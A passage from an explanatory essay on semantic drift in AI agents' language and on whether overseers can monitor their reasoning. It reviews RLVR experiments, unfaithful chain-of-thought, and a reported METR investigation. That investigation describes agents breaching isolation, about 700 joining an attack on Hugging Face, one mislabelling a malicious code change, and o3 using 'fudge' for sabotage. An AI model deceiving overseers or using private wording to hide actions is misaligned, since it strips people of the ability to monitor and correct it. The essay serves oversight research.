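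- **RLVR sets no limit on drift.** Sullivan and Koller count any sequence of models as an RLVR run if the expected reward never falls. They mix the starting model with one that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer. As the share of this strange model grows, the reward never falls and the drift increases without limit.
- **Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit.** The examples include reasoning, so a model that stopped giving such reasoning any probability would fit the examples worse. The limit is finite, but it may be large.
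- **Any cap on drift also caps the reward.** The best possible model always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, so the model's divergence from them is infinite. Any finite cap rules this model out, and a looser cap always allows a slightly higher reward.

The definition is too broad for an overseer's purposes. Unlike a fluency score, it takes the question into account, so it would register a swapped word. But it combines swapped words, broken grammar, unusual style and lack of variety in one number. Suppose people call a red cube "red" 99% of the time and mistakenly call it "blue" 1% of the time, and a model that has swapped the words does the reverse. Its drift is 4.5. Another model uses every word correctly but has become repetitive. Where people choose equally among eight harmless phrasings, it uses one 99.3% of the time and each of the others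 0.1% of the time. Its drift is 4.0. The two scores are close, even though an overseer has good reason to worry about the swapped colors and little reason to worry about the repetition.

The theorem about capping drift holds even if the reasoning does not change. Suppose people answer an easy question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes the same reasoning as people but makes fewer mistakes in the final answer. If all wrong answers are counted as one, the model's drift is 0.14 when it is right 99% of the time and 0.37 when it is right 99.9% of the time. The drift grows without limit as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

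Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they still count it as a change in what the reasoning means to the model. Their interpretation is much less convincing for this easy question, where the model has only become more reliable, than for the hard problems they have in mind.

The loss from a cap could also be very small. In this example, a cap of 0.37 would lower accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they have not established how steeply the reward rises with drift, and none of their experiments tests this theorem. The theorem therefore does not show that a developer has to give up readable English to get a better model.

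Their theorem about unlimited drift doesn't settle the matter for an overseer either, because its proof relies on reasoning so unlike human writing that anyone would notice. The swap argument for two agents is more relevant. A model that swapped two words throughout its reasoning, and interpreted each as the other, would give the same answers and earn the same reward.

### Small models and math problems

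Sullivan and Koller compare the two kinds of training on three small base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Base models have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. Sullivan and Koller trained each model both ways on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems, using five random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

Sullivan and Koller couldn't calculate drift directly, so they measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. They cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the start to nine-tenths of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models then guessed which answer the writer was heading for, without seeing the question. In a further test, the readers were the other four copies of the same model, trained the same way with different seeds.

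The table shows accuracy on the math problems and the gaps in legibility. Each gap is the legibility of the RLVR model's reasoning minus the legibility of the fine-tuned model's, summarized as an area under a curve over all the cut-off points. A negative gap means the RLVR model's reasoning was harder to follow.

| Model | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Gap with outside readers | Gap with other copies |
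|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The gaps with outside readers were almost the same when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy, at −0.28, −0.18 and 0.01.

Sullivan and Koller explain the difference between the models by how new the task was to each. Before training, Qwen already reached the right answer about 61% of the time but often went on to write further questions and answers, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama started at 8% and Gemma at 3%, so both had to learn new ways of solving the problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of learning something new. The results fit this conclusion, but they come from only three models and one set of problems, and only Qwen already knew the task.

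Sullivan and Koller take the negative gaps between copies of Llama and Gemma as evidence that each run drifts in its own direction, so that even a model with the same training might be an unreliable monitor. But the readers in this test also differed in their training, so the gaps may instead mean that RLVR made the copies worse at guessing an answer from partial reasoning, whichever model wrote it.

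The outside readers are a weak stand-in for people. They have 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and they may have found the fine-tuned models' reasoning easier to follow partly because their own training included many solutions in the GSM8K style.

The legibility test can also miss a changed word. In one problem, a man takes his newly adopted dog to a groomer, who charges $100 and gives him a 30% discount. The RLVR-trained Llama wrote that "the total cost of the dog" was $100, subtracted the $30 discount, and gave the cost of the dog as $70. It then correctly gave $70 as the cost of the grooming. Sullivan and Koller present this as a change in what the model's terms refer to. A reader who follows only the numbers would still guess $70, so the test would count the reasoning as legible.

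The RLVR-trained Gemma produced a similar example on a problem in which Lily made 50 friends and Amy made 20 more. It worked out that Amy had 70, then wrote that Lily had 100, and added 20 to get the correct total of 120. Anyone who used this reasoning to find out how many friends Lily made would get the wrong number.

These are single examples from weak models, and either could be an ordinary mistake. To find out whether "the cost of the dog" has a consistent new meaning, a tester could give the model many problems that state both the price of a dog and the price of grooming it.

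### Unreadable and misleading text in larger models

Much of the evidence from larger models concerns text that people can't read. Sullivan and Koller reprint a passage of GPT-5's reasoning that includes "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". They also cite Jose (2025), who found illegible stretches in otherwise sound reasoning by frontier models. Removing these stretches made the models perform considerably worse, so the models were evidently using text that people couldn't understand. Illegible text is a serious obstacle to oversight, but an overseer can at least see that it is illegible.

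Some text is odd but still readable. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. A reader who doesn't know this use of "land" will notice the problem and can look it up.

Fluent text can also mislead when no word has changed meaning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. An overseer who checked the meaning of each word would not discover that the argument doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

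Reports of words with a shifted meaning are rarer. The clearest is still o3's "fudge" for "sabotage", and even that could be a euphemism.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, covers a much larger set of messages between agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test of hacking skills, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of context, even though most of the words were English.

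For some time they took "PHASEONE" to be a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was the name of an agent. The mistake was easy to make because "phase one" makes sense as the name of a stage.

The agents also gave ordinary words their own meanings. They called the scoring program "causal" because they expected it to check how an agent had obtained its answer as well as whether the answer was right. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen the answer in a way they expected the scorer to reject. An outsider might well take "poisoned" to mean someone had tampered with the agent.

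Other agents usually seemed to understand messages that looked too short to make sense alone. METR suggests this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

This is a private vocabulary, but it is probably not semantic drift as defined here. The messages came from a test, not a training run, so the agents most likely picked up the terms from one another's messages. The investigators could work out the terms because they also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. With only the messages, they would have had much less evidence.

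In the same incident, an agent gave a malicious code change a false, harmless-sounding description, which misleads because its words have their usual meanings. Agents might also conceal their intentions deliberately, although OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents models' limited control over their written reasoning as reassuring.

### Whether a firmer grip on English is enough

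Large language models have learned English far better than the small networks in the early experiments did. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that a model could use words with "completely different meanings" that people cannot decode. But they argue that, in practice, training on human text gives models a strong tendency to use language much as people do, so people can understand their reasoning by default.

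The two-button game supports this argument, since agents that start with a firm grasp of the English meanings keep them. A good start therefore protects against drift that grows out of early mistakes. It protects less when a new meaning has a steady advantage, as in the storage example, where the operator knew what "archive" meant before training began.

Korbak and colleagues warn that models' tendency to write legibly may not last. Earlier training methods took nearly all their feedback from people, but training on outcomes alone may no longer reward legible writing, especially if developers do much more of this training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can make reasoning easier to monitor.

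Sullivan and Koller test whether a reader can guess the answer from partial reasoning, while *Monitorability as a Free Gift* multiplies two rates: the share of relevant cases that a monitor flags and the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flags 80% of the relevant cases and leaves alone 90% of the others would score 0.72. If a word changes meaning and the monitor depends on it, the score falls, which makes it more useful to an overseer than a rating of how clear the text is. But a word that appears in only a few cases would hardly affect the score.

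Korbak and colleagues suggest, among other checks, having another language model rate how clear and coherent the reasoning is. A model that had swapped the meanings of two words could easily pass that check. They also suggest testing directly how well monitors catch misbehavior, which would be more likely to reveal the change.

### Agents that have never trained together

Most agents in use today are language models that developers trained separately, without a shared reward, and then connected. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) notes that such agents mostly exchange natural language, and argues that their training gives them no structural support for keeping their meanings consistent with one another. This weakens coordination, but it also means that training gives them no obvious way to develop private meanings together.

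Models from different developers generally don't train together, which is a good reason to think that semantic drift is unlikely for now in a system that combines them. Two other situations are less reassuring. A reasoning model always trains with itself, since the same network writes the reasoning and uses it. And when many copies of one model work together, they will all share any new use of a word that developed during that model's training.

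Developers have also begun to train agents to work together. One researcher noted during METR's investigation that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. METR did not look into how they were trained, so it is unknown whether the training involved a shared reward or affected the agents' language.

### Teaching the monitor the new meanings

A monitor might learn to follow changes in how the agents use words. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers may need to train a separate model to translate reasoning into text that a monitor can check.

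Such a translator could not learn from the messages alone that "archive" now means delete. It would need records of what the agents did after each message, and a developer who has those records can already build a table of what each word stands for. The translator would also need retraining whenever the agents train further, and separate data for every run if Sullivan and Koller are right that each run drifts differently.

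A translation can also be fluent but misleading, so the overseer has to scrutinize it as they would the original message. Andreas and colleagues' translations of agent messages helped a simulated reader only a little. Current models would surely do better, but when METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help them read transcripts, they found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary failed to make clear that the agent's behavior was malicious. A monitor that has learned the agents' usage may interpret "archive" correctly and still report to the overseer that the agents archived the files.

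### Watching what the agents do

An overseer could instead ignore the messages and watch the agents' actions. In the storage example, someone who looked for the invoices in long-term storage would have found the problem the next morning.

Actions are better evidence than messages when the overseer can observe them in time. But messages can reveal a plan before anyone carries it out, and some actions look harmless until their purpose is known. Korbak and colleagues point out that models have written things such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning while misbehaving, and that monitors may catch more misbehavior when they can see the reasoning as well as the actions.

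An overseer can treat a message as a prediction and check it against what happened. If "archive" has its ordinary meaning, the files should turn up in long-term storage. If 95 in 100 archive orders leave no copy, checking one at random has a 95% chance of exposing the change. If only 5 in 100 leave no copy, the overseer would have to check 59 randomly chosen orders to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that left no copy.

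*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* proposes that anyone making a claim about oversight should state which property it concerns, what text they examined, how much access they had and how the evidence supports it. The overseer of the storage agents could honestly report, for example, "I read every order the planner sent last month. For 59 randomly chosen orders to archive files, I found the copies in long-term storage. I have not checked what the agents mean by 'back up'."
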